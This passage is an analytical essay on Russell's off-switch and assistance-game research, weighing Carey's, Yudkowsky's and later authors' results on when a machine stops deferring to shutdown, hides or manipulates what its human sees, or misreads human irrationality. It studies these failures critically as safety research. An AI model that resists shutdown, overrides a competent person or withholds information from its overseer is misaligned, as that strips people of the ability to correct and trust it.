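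This reply refutes the claim that uncertainty about preferences fails even when everything else goes well, but it doesn't help a designer who can't check that the prior includes the truth. A defender can rightly say that a bug in the source code would threaten almost any approach to safe AI, but designs differ in how much harm a given bug does. With Carey's hard-coded response and no detour, the human loses at most 1 point from the same sign error.

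*Human Compatible* gave roughly this kind of answer. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Turner (2019), who had spent two summers at Russell's Berkeley centre, wrote that Russell "partially addresses" fully updated deference by advising that the prior include the true preferences. Turner couldn't see how the book dealt with a machine that works out everything about a person's behaviour and then no longer accepts correction, though he allowed that this might be fine if the machine could extract her true preferences.

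Turner worried mainly that the approach needs many components to be "right enough". He preferred a machine that predicts how highly a person would rate each action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected prediction errors to make this machine less useful, but almost never hostile. A commenter replied that the machine would also have to learn what "thinking it over at length" means, so the design might not be much more robust.

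### What Russell and Yudkowsky said to each other

Alexander added replies from Russell and Yudkowsky to his post. Russell objected to the phrase "kicked the can up a meta-level", Alexander's description of a machine that learns preferences by a rule people still have to write. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but anyone can write down an algorithm and prove it correct, and he saw that as real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but argued that if the rule learns the wrong thing, the machine will still refuse to be shut down. Russell's comparison is weak on this point because mathematicians can prove a square-root algorithm correct by using an exact definition of a square root, and nobody has an equivalent definition of human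 preferences to check the rule against.

Russell replied that the machine starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He wrote that absolutely certain and absolutely incorrect knowledge "should never happen". Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further evidence to settle its remaining doubts, which may be long before it is certain, and that it then acts on the average of the possibilities left.

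The distinction matters because Russell, in an interview that same autumn, called the machine's uncertainty about human objectives permanent. Some uncertainty may be permanent yet give the machine no reason to defer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contains a lemma on how much a machine can learn by watching a person pursue one of two goals. If every best action for the true goal is also a best action for the other, one observation can't make the machine certain, even if the person never errs. Suppose the machine starts at 50–50, the true goal has one best action, and the other goal has that action and one more. Seeing the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds. If the two goals have the same best actions, watching never changes the probabilities. Unless it can learn more in some other way, the machine then stays uncertain forever and gains nothing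 by waiting.

Russell also applied the off-switch game to a machine that is considering the action "do nothing, keep observing". If there is any chance that people would object, for example because the machine uses scarce resources or is blocking a railway line, it will announce its plan and let them switch it off. If observing is absolutely guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?"

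That is correct for a machine that gives some probability to its own continued operation being bad for people. Alexander's machine gives it none, at least with the numbers above. Under each of its theories, staying on leads to 100 and being switched off leads to 70, so it assigns probability 1 to a sensible person leaving it running. Like the booking program whose prior runs from 10 to 60, it gains nothing by asking. The guarantee that observing is harmless comes from the machine's own model, and the dispute is over whether that model is right.

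Russell's most interesting reply concerned near misses. Suppose the prior leaves out the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, so that a machine maximising it gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. He wrote that this is "still probably way better than their own unaided efforts". This is a sound argument about benefit, and *Human Compatible* had not made it in its advice about priors. But he measures the error by how much people lose, and a small error in a model can cause a large loss. Carey's faulty machine differs from the working one by a single plus sign, and it takes the route that loses 50 points because it expects 54. The argument also doesn't show that the machine would accept shutdown. Alexander had pointed out that a machine that is only 0.1 per cent wrong would resist shutdown too, and Russell's answer is in effect that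 people wouldn't need to shut it down.

Alexander declined to judge between them, but he thought they disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a model that nobody can correct. He thought everything Russell wrote made sense if it couldn't, and everything Yudkowsky wrote made sense if it could. Yudkowsky's side is also partly assertion, because he gave no proof in the exchange for his claim that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up far from true human values.

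### When the machine only thinks it knows

The idea that a machine which knows our preferences need not defer recurs throughout the debate. Milli and colleagues proved a version of it, and it is the core of the best reply to fully updated deference. As a reply to Carey, though, it assumes that the machine's beliefs about our preferences are correct, and in Carey's cases they are not. Suppose two booking programs both have priors from 10 to 60 for the value of a booking, but the true value is 35 for one and −40 for the other. They have the same probabilities and expect the same gain from asking, so both book. Since neither program can tell whether its confidence is justified, the rule "defer unless you know" has the same effect on both as "defer unless you are confident".

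Unlike the program, the designers can doubt the prior. If they forced the program to ask every time, with a penalty of 2 points, the payoff would fall from 35 to 33 when the prior is right. When the true value is −40 and Alice refuses, the payoff would rise from −40 to −2. The designers should therefore insist on asking if they think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the prior is wrong in this way, provided that Alice answers reliably. The program will calculate no benefit from the rule even when the rule leaves Alice 38 points better off. Carey's module is meant to cover this gap.

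Designers could instead build in some probability that the machine's whole model is wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of −40, the program would be just indifferent between asking and booking. Building in this doubt would fix the example because the designers know which error to include, but nobody knew to include the sign error. Neth argues that general self-doubt also helps less than it seems to. Exact updating of probabilities is computationally intractable, so a realistic machine will only approximate it, and a sensible one should allow for faults in its own reasoning. In some situations, such a machine can rationally turn down free information, including Alice's answer.

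Neth also considers a program that may mishear her. With the prior from −10 to 90, asking gains only half a point even when the program hears her perfectly. If it expects to confuse "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value, so the program overrides her even if its model is perfectly accurate.

Soon after Russell's book, at least one survey by other researchers accepted Carey's point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites him as showing that a machine may still resist correction if designers don't specify its uncertainty about the reward function appropriately. In the abstract of *If We Succeed*, Russell promises that uncertainty about the objective makes machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential". The text adds the condition about the support and bias of the prior, which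 is the assumption Carey attacked. Stating the condition makes clear when the theorem applies, but not how designers can meet it or what the machine will do if they fail.

In the 2022 exchange, Russell answered Yudkowsky's version of the objection mainly by saying that a machine that is certain of a wrong model should never exist. This is sound design advice, and it repeats what the book said about priors. But Carey's argument was about what happens when designers build such a machine anyway, and people want an off switch largely for that case. Judging by these two texts, Russell has not answered Carey, and he has conceded no more than he had by 2019. He treats a wrong prior as a mistake for designers to avoid, whereas his 2017 paper with Milli treated it as nearly certain and began to work out what a robot should do about it.

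## What did the program's own later theorems show about deference?

Carey kept the rules of the off-switch game and put an error into the machine's model. Several of Russell's collaborators have since changed the rules instead, and found that a machine can stop deferring even when its model has no errors.

### More than one round

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxed three assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the human never errs, and that asking the human carries no penalty. Freedman had already co-written a 2020 paper with Russell on the benefits of assistance games. She and Gleave count a machine as corrigible if it proposes its action and gives the human a chance to shut it off before it acts.

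In the original game, the machine loses no future value by switching off, because the game ends then anyway. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds. One action is worth −1 to the human each time and another is worth 1, but the machine doesn't know either value. When it proposes the bad action, the human tells it to shut off, and it correctly concludes that the action is worth zero or less. If it obeys, the total is 0. If it stays on and does nothing for the rest of that round, it can propose the other action next and collect up to 99 points. It can't lose anything by staying on, so it ignores the order.

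Part of the trouble is that the human can give only two answers, so she has to say "shut off" even when she only wants to reject the machine's proposal. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human will say "wait" whenever some other action is worth doing, so if she says "shut off", the machine learns that it has nothing to gain by staying on, and it obeys.

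This repair assumes that she never says "shut off" by mistake. Mistakes are more likely in a long game, where she has to judge plans that run for many rounds and branch according to her own later answers. Freedman and Gleave expect her error rate to rise with the length of the plan, which makes the machine more likely to disregard her.

The suggested repair for human error is for the person to approve only plans in which the machine asks again before each small step, since she can judge small steps reliably. But the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A household robot that asks permission to pick up a mug, and again to rinse a plate, takes up so much attention that it is practically useless. Once questions take time, the best machine will skip some of them and act on its own judgement. The repair therefore makes the third assumption, free feedback, much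 harder to defend.

A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are safe to judge at all, since nobody could usefully approve the individual bits that a machine sends over the internet. One of the authors agreed and added that "small" has no natural meaning here. The original CIRL paper treats making paperclips as a single action, but a designer could just as well choose bending a piece of wire or running a paperclip factory.

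These failures are fairly mild. In the 100-round game, the machine never takes the action that the human rejected. It pauses and asks about something else. Freedman and Gleave therefore propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and suggest that it "may fail gracefully". So far they base that hope on a few toy cases. One of the two clarified in the comments on their post that only some of the behaviour it describes is nearly corrigible, and that this may not be typical of assistance games.

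### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, keeps the single round, the rational human and the machine's ability to consult the human without penalty, but changes what the players can see. Chance picks a state of the world, and each player receives an observation that may reveal all of it, part of it or nothing. The machine then has the same three options as in the original game, and the two players still receive identical payoffs. Both know the rules, including the probabilities and the payoffs.

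Garber and colleagues study the pairs of strategies with the highest average payoff. If the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, the machine always waits in at least one of these pairs. This extends the original theorem to a human who may see only part of the state. If the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, the machine never waits in at least one of these pairs, much as in fully updated deference. The new results concern the cases in between.

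Their example is a coding assistant that is about to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows which versions the code is compatible with. In the basic example, always asking earns 1 point on average, but the best strategy earns 1.75 because it has the machine run one type of code without asking. So a machine with a correct model can still bypass a perfectly rational human.

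In a more surprising variant of the example, there are three versions of the system and two types of code, all equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the payoffs for running it are as follows.

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, running the code loses points on average (0.5 for A and 1 for B), so she refuses. If it is a 2, running the code earns 3 points, so she agrees. This happens a third of the time, so asking her earns 1 point on average for either type. Running the code without asking would average 2/3 of a point for A and 1/3 for B, so the machine does best by asking about both.

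Suppose the human can now see the whole version number. She refuses on version 1.0, because the payoffs of +1 for code A and −5 for code B average −2. She now agrees on version 1.1, because −2 for code A and +3 for code B average +0.5. Her answers are all right for code B, so asking about it is worth 2 points. For code A, she turns down a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Asking about code A is now worth only 1/3 of a point, while running it without asking is still worth 2/3, so the machine doesn't ask. It therefore asks her half as often as before, although she has strictly more information.

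The best averages show what this does to her payoff. The last two rows follow from the same payoffs.

| What the human sees | Machine with code A | Machine with code B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First digit only | Asks | Asks | 1 |
| Full version | Runs it | Asks | 4/3 |
| Full version, with a rule that the machine must ask | Asks | Asks | 7/6 |
| Full version and type of code | Asks | Asks | 5/3 |

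She is better off with a full version number and a machine that bypasses her than when the machine always asked her. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, giving either player more information never lowers the best average payoff. So only one of the two theorems on Russell's 2019 slide holds here. The machine is still beneficial to her, but it no longer always has an incentive to let her switch it off.

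Garber and colleagues argue that this matters because the payoff may leave out part of what the human cares about. For example, she may object to a program running code on her computer without permission, even if the code usually works.

Giving the machine less information can also backfire. In another of their examples, a machine decides whether to fix all the bugs in a user's code. The fixes help a novice but may damage an expert's code, and only the user knows which she is. If the machine can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. An expert with some bugs is then worse off, because the machine no longer asks her first.

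If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies, as in the last row of the table. Limited communication, however, can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the machine observes one of three things. If it can't send any messages, it always defers. If it has two possible messages, it uses them to distinguish the two rarer observations and acts on its own after the common one. The game can be designed to make deference as rare as desired in this case. With three messages, the machine always defers again.

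None of this requires the human to guess why the machine is asking. The file-deletion result holds even if she ignores the machine's choice to wait. Garber and colleagues admit, though, that they don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples. They also show that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general, so a real machine may not find the ones they describe.

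### Hiding things from the person it serves

Giving the human more information can lower the payoff if she doesn't take the machine's choices into account. A machine that shares her goals may therefore have a reason to keep her less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, examined such reasons in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, using games with many steps where the players can also affect what the other sees. An action *interferes* with the human's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but would give her strictly more information.

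A machine that shares a human's goal sometimes has no reason to hide things from her. Suppose the machine installs software on a remote computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it, so the payoff is 0. If the machine switches logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average payoff rises to 0.5. The machine therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. An earlier paper co-written by Emmons and Russell showed that training on people's ratings, the usual way to tune chatbots, can reward a system for hiding error messages.

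The logging case illustrates a theorem that if the human's observations determine the machine's, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the machine never takes an interfering action. A machine with private information may do best by interfering. For example, the human might ask for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Only the machine has the information about which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can't send her a message. Its best strategy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever she picks will work.

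Emmons and colleagues add that this looks different if the human knows the machine's strategy. If she knows that it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that avoids interference in this wider sense. They also prove that if the machine can freely send her any message, it has no need to interfere even at the level of single actions. But they expect that in practice messages will take time to read and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other.

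The machine may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, she picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about which company made the processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice shows only which company she prefers. Later the machine will have to choose between the two types for her, so it does best to make one of the computers look like a graphics machine and see which she picks.

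Most people would call that a trick, but Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the machine's strategy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are. The incentive to interfere disappears if she uses her choice as a code for her main preference, though they consider this implausible. It also disappears if she and the machine can talk freely in both directions.

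Human error gives the machine a third reason to withhold information, even when communication is free. Suppose a human is unsure which of two settings to use for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The machine can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which tells her only which setting is better. She is noisily rational, so she errs more when less is at stake. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting about 27 per cent of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7, for an average of about 3.86. With the summary, she knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she errs less than 2 per cent of the time and averages about 3.93. The machine therefore shows her the summary. Neither of them has private information, so sending messages couldn't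 achieve the same result.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, of which she sees one and the machine may see the other, and the machine can hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the machine did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products wasted more of her information. The machine did best by hiding more products when it had more private information, and by hiding none when it had no private information.

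An off switch is only as useful as the information its owner has, so this work bears on shutdown even though that isn't its subject. If the machine is wrong about one version of CUDA and deletes it from the list, the human can't point out the error because she never sees that version. Hiding things helps her when the machine's beliefs are right, but when they are wrong, it removes some of the evidence she would need to correct them.

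### Russell's summary, and what the results mean for Carey

Russell mentioned this work in progress in a 2024 talk, a few months before the two papers appeared. He compared the danger to a child who tidies a bedroom by shoving everything under the bed. He said that this "doesn't happen in this game", but that there are "other failure modes that we have to be careful of". The logging example supports him if he meant that the machine has no reason to hide its failures to look good. But the CUDA list shows that the machine does sometimes hide things. The phrase "other failure modes" also doesn't indicate that one of them is bypassing the off switch, although he had just described being able to turn a machine off as "the core of the control problem".

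None of this answers Carey's objection. Garber and colleagues list his paper among those that relax a different assumption, that the human and the machine have exactly the same payoffs, and they keep that assumption themselves. In their game the machine's payoff table is always right. Their results make Carey's problem somewhat worse, because they give the machine more occasions to act without asking, when nobody can catch an error in its model.

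Suppose, in the file-deletion game, that running code A on version 1.1 really loses 50 points but the machine's table lists −2. The machine runs code A without asking, and the average falls from 4/3 to about −6.7. If a rule made it ask every time, a human who knows the true figure would refuse on version 1.1, and the average would be 1. When the table is right, the rule lowers the average by only 1/6 of a point. Designers should therefore impose the rule if they think the chance of this error is more than about 2 per cent.

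Garber and colleagues, including Russell, concede the narrower point that uncertainty plus a rational human is not enough for deference. Russell's 2022 condition about the support and bias of the prior doesn't cover this failure, since the machine's prior is correct. The missing condition is that the machine knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, which is unlikely to be true of a capable machine.

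In a comment under the 2022 post, Gleave accepted Carey's point about misspecification, but wrote that to the best of his knowledge Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors "never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced". That is a fair defence of their papers, but a weaker defence of Russell's 2019 slides, whose claims were unconditional.

Gleave remarked that the 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance games doesn't address corrigibility directly. A commenter who writes as one of its authors replied that this was deliberate, because the best strategies in both assistance games and ordinary reward learning "would tend to avoid shutdown". Russell is a co-author of that paper. If the commenter speaks for the paper, at least one member of the group thought by 2022 that assistance games had no special advantage on shutdown. *If We Succeed*, published that year, still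 presented their handling of shutdown as one of their main attractions.

The same thread contains a more basic disagreement about what to fix. One commenter argued that human error is mostly harmless if the machine knows exactly how people err, and that the real danger is a machine that is wrong about how they err. One of the post's authors agreed that this is a severe problem and wrote that reducing such misspecification to zero "seems categorically impossible", short of fully simulating human minds. Researchers could still use cognitive science to build better models of people, but the author preferred systems that stay safe when their model of people is wrong, perhaps by keeping several models in play or by giving up Bayesian updating.

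## Can a machine learn preferences without a correct model of human irrationality?

A machine that learns what people want by watching them needs a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how people's preferences produce their actions, including their mistakes. The shutdown results all included such a model. Alice answered correctly, tossed a coin, or erred at a rate the program knew. Critics object that nobody has a correct behaviour model of real people, and that no amount of watching them will produce one.

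### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann gave this objection its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A machine that watches her sees only the actions. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer would teach it nothing more.

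Even a machine that watched all of Alice's choices couldn't tell what she wants, because any behaviour fits any reward function if we assume a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning preferences into choices. Suppose Alice turns down a noisy hotel. She may hate noise and choose sensibly. She may love noise and reliably choose whatever suits her least. Or she may want nothing and refuse hotels out of habit. She would make the same choices in all three cases.

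The machine can't guarantee a good result by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall in reward would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits everything it knows.

Scientists face a similar problem because many theories fit any set of data, and they usually choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain Alice's behaviour contain enough information to compute that behaviour, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are barely more complex than the behaviour. In one, she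 wants nothing and her planner just outputs what she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and earns a point for doing exactly what she does. In a third, she always picks the worst option and loses a point for doing exactly what she does.

The sensible explanation also has a reversed version. Let p be the planner and R the reward function, so that p(R) is Alice's behaviour. The reversed planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives p(R) again. The reversed explanation predicts every action equally well, and its program is longer only by the few symbols needed to flip two signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a rational Alice with one set of preferences from an anti-rational Alice with the opposite set.

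Parts of the argument are not proven. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are full of arbitrary detail, such as people's bids for goods depending on irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the mirror image is a problem even if this conjecture is false, because it is about as complex as the sensible explanation.

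People nonetheless routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

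The theorems about assistance games already assume how the human's choices relate to her reward function, so the result doesn't refute them. It does mean that the designers have to supply this assumption, and that they can't check it just by seeing how well the machine predicts people.

### What a wrong behaviour model does to the off switch

The booking program's prior runs evenly from −40 to 60. If Alice answers wrongly with probability p, asking her is worth 18 − 26p, because she blocks a fraction p of the good bookings and lets through the same fraction of the bad ones. Booking without asking is worth 10, so the program stops asking once p exceeds about 0.31.

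That is the right decision if the program knows p, but in practice it has only an estimate.

| Alice's true error rate | Program's estimate | What it does | Average result | Best available | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | Asks | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 35% | Books without asking | 10 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| 0% | 35% | Books without asking | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 40% | 10% | Asks | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 |

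An error in the estimate of Alice's rationality does no harm until the estimate crosses the threshold. Past that point, a program that underestimates her rationality overrides a competent person and calculates that this is for her benefit. The program could easily make this error, because if its model omits one of her preferences, it counts the refusals that preference causes as mistakes.

Now suppose that p is instead the probability that Alice is the reversed Alice, who always says the opposite of what suits her. After a single "no" the calculation is the same, and the program books anyway if it puts p above 31 per cent. But asking again helps only with random errors, not with a systematic one. If Alice errs independently 30 per cent of the time, the chance that the booking is good is 39 per cent after one "no" and about 2 per cent after five in a row. If there is a 30 per cent chance that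 she is reversed, the chance that the booking is good stays at 39 per cent however many times she says "no".

The program could learn more by watching Alice answer questions about many different bookings. Its prior implies that a rational Alice would approve 60 per cent of them and a reversed Alice 40 per cent, so in time it could tell the two apart. This works only because the designers' prior already assumes that most bookings are good for her. If the prior ran evenly from −50 to 50, both Alices would approve half the bookings, and the program could never tell which one it was watching.

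Armstrong and Mindermann also point out a darker consequence of the argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot needn't obey every order from an irrational person. If a person isn't fully rational, a machine that maximises her reward can gain by taking her decisions away from her, or by changing her into someone who pursues her own reward perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination. If her reward function gave weight to making her own decisions, the machine would gain less, but only if it had learned that preference correctly.

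### Which errors are harmless

Designers have to assume some model of human behaviour, so it matters which wrong models do damage. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines the three most widely used. The *optimality* model assumes that a person always takes a best action. The *Boltzmann-rational* model, a standard form of noisy rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power βQ, where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β sets how reliable she is. If Alice chooses between hotels worth 2 points and 1 point, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3. The *maximal causal entropy* model assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

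Skalse and Abate consider a machine that assumes one behaviour model while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the machine settles on a reward function that would explain her behaviour if its model were right. They count the error as harmless if this inferred reward function is always equivalent to her true one. Their strict standard treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order, while their looser standard requires only that the same policies are best under both.

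A lemma shows that an error in the behaviour model is harmless exactly when the person acts as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function.

The lemma shows that a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model is harmless even by the strict standard, because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as it did for the maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues. The same is true of a wrong weight on randomness in the causal entropy model.

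The looser standard allows much larger departures from the Boltzmann-rational model. It requires only that in every situation her most likely actions are exactly the best ones, and that she has some chance of taking each of the others. It doesn't matter how she spreads her mistakes among the bad options.

The optimality model, by contrast, tolerates no error, at least in the version where the person may take any of the best actions. The model makes the same prediction for all reward functions that share the same best policies, so no departure from that prediction is harmless. A machine that uses this model has to treat a person's mistake as one of the best actions available.

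A machine that models people as Boltzmann-rational can cope with random slips, but not with a bias that makes the wrong choice the usual one. Suppose a distant hotel saves Alice 10 points today, and the extra travel loses her 30 points tomorrow. She counts tomorrow's losses at a fifth of their real size, so the distant hotel looks 4 points better and she usually picks it. The machine concludes that the travel bothers her by less than 10 points. It will keep booking distant hotels that leave her 20 points worse off, and each time she picks one herself, it becomes more confident in its conclusion.

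Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this kind of damage in simulations with random decision problems and with a car. They compared a machine that had the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between irrationalities. With the correct model, the machine sometimes learned the reward better because the person was irrational.

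The machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper package and so picks the one with flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she compared the two on their merits wrongly concludes that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they found, the robot takes her choice to be the worst possible one for her true reward, and moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. They found that some of these errors do much less harm than others, so designers may limit the damage by erring in the less harmful direction.

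Skalse and Abate's equivalence also applies to one environment at a time. Two reward functions can have the same best policy in one city and different best policies in another. Designers want machines to learn rewards, not just copy behaviour, so that the machines can act well in new places.

### How small an error can mislead

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) investigates whether slight errors in a model of human behaviour can be disastrous. Dragan had co-written the first assistance-game papers with Russell. The three write that if small errors can be catastrophic, "the entire framework of reward learning seems ill-fated", because nobody will ever have a perfect model of people. In that case, better psychology wouldn't rescue the program.

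They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every action and grows as the probabilities differ more. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true reward parameters and those the machine infers by maximum likelihood.

Their negative result is a theorem about problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any behaviour model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that tolerance in every situation and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Yet when the machine uses the model to infer that person's true reward, its squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

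An example in their paper illustrates this. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers or high ones. Suppose she picks 0.9, and the machine, assuming she is Boltzmann-rational, infers that θ is near 1. In fact her θ is almost 0, but people with a θ that low have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk almost never affects what she does, so the model is nearly perfect, yet the machine has inferred a θ at the wrong end of the scale.

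Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the action that the machine happened to observe. They rule such cases out by assuming that the probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this assumption they prove that

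expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the behaviour model,

where c measures how sharply the person's actions distinguish one reward from another. Halving the error in the behaviour model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. The assumption can fail even in ordinary problems, and they give a simple navigation task where it does.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases, a false belief about how actions affect the world and *myopia*, or undue weight on near-term rewards. These bounds can be too loose to be reassuring. With five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a person's beliefs about the world allows a divergence of up to 1,000.

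Their experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, simulated people tried to reach a goal of unknown value without falling into lava, and could settle for a nearer reward worth 1 point. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the people underestimated this chance and others were myopic. In every case, a small divergence in behaviour produced only a small error in the inferred value of the goal. The same held for a spacecraft-landing game in which the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad.

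Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing a version of the landing game and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a behaviour model that assumed near-perfect play and gradually mixed in the imitation model. As the mixture came closer to how the players behaved, the inferred landing position became more accurate, with no sign of a sudden failure.

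That is good evidence that improving a behaviour model helps, at least when the unknown reward is a single number. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct behaviour model would identify one true reward. Their divergence compares how the real person and the modelled person would behave *given the true reward*. The researchers could calculate it because they had placed the landing pad themselves, but someone who watches Alice in ordinary life doesn't know the true reward. The reversed explanation predicts her behaviour perfectly, yet it is as wrong as possible about how she would behave given what she really wants. Hong and colleagues also warn that a designer may rely on their bound where its conditions fail and get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

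### Russell's reply and the chess player

Armstrong and Mindermann thank Russell in their acknowledgements. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats irrationality as a complication in learning preferences, not as a reason to doubt that machines can learn them.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls human irrationality the "first difficulty" in learning preferences from behaviour, and attributes it partly to people's limited computing power. Someone who loses a chess game has made at least one mistake that led to a forced loss. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might well conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this, he writes, the machine must "take into account the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans".

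He adds that limited computing power also makes people organise their lives in layers. Someone writing an essay commits to the essay, then to the introduction, then to a sentence, and only then moves her fingers, rather than choosing among all possible sequences of words. A machine probably needs a good deal of information about these layers to interpret a keystroke. This makes the task harder than correcting a list of known biases, because a sensible action at one level may look pointless at another.

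The chess example is persuasive because everybody knows that chess players want to win. The rules define the reward, so an observer can identify mistakes. Without that knowledge, the observer can't tell a weak player who wants to win from a strong one who is losing on purpose. The example therefore relies on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs. Russell's answer works where people agree on the goal, but in most of life the goal is less clear than in chess.

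Studying how people think, as well as what they do, could help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and calling fits both. An observer who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner. But the parts of a brain aren't labeled, so he would also need to know what the parts of the algorithm represent.

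Russell's point about limited computation suggests another possibility. Many biases may be the best that a mind with limited resources can do, in which case designers could derive the planner from those limits instead of guessing it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea, citing work by Russell on it, but object that it seems extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false. The second objection seems weaker than the first, because a theory of limited computation could constrain the planner without settling what the goals are. It would then leave some of the ambiguity in place, however.

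Russell listed irrationality among the open problems in 2022, and in his 2024 talk human "sub rationality" was still something to work on, so of the four verdicts, *left as an open problem* fits best. Even so, the guarantee now has a more demanding condition: designers have to specify, or find a way to learn, how people's minds turn preferences into actions. Machines were supposed to learn preferences so that designers wouldn't have to specify them. Specifying how people think may be easier, since their habits of thought may have more in common than their preferences do, but designers can still get it wrong.

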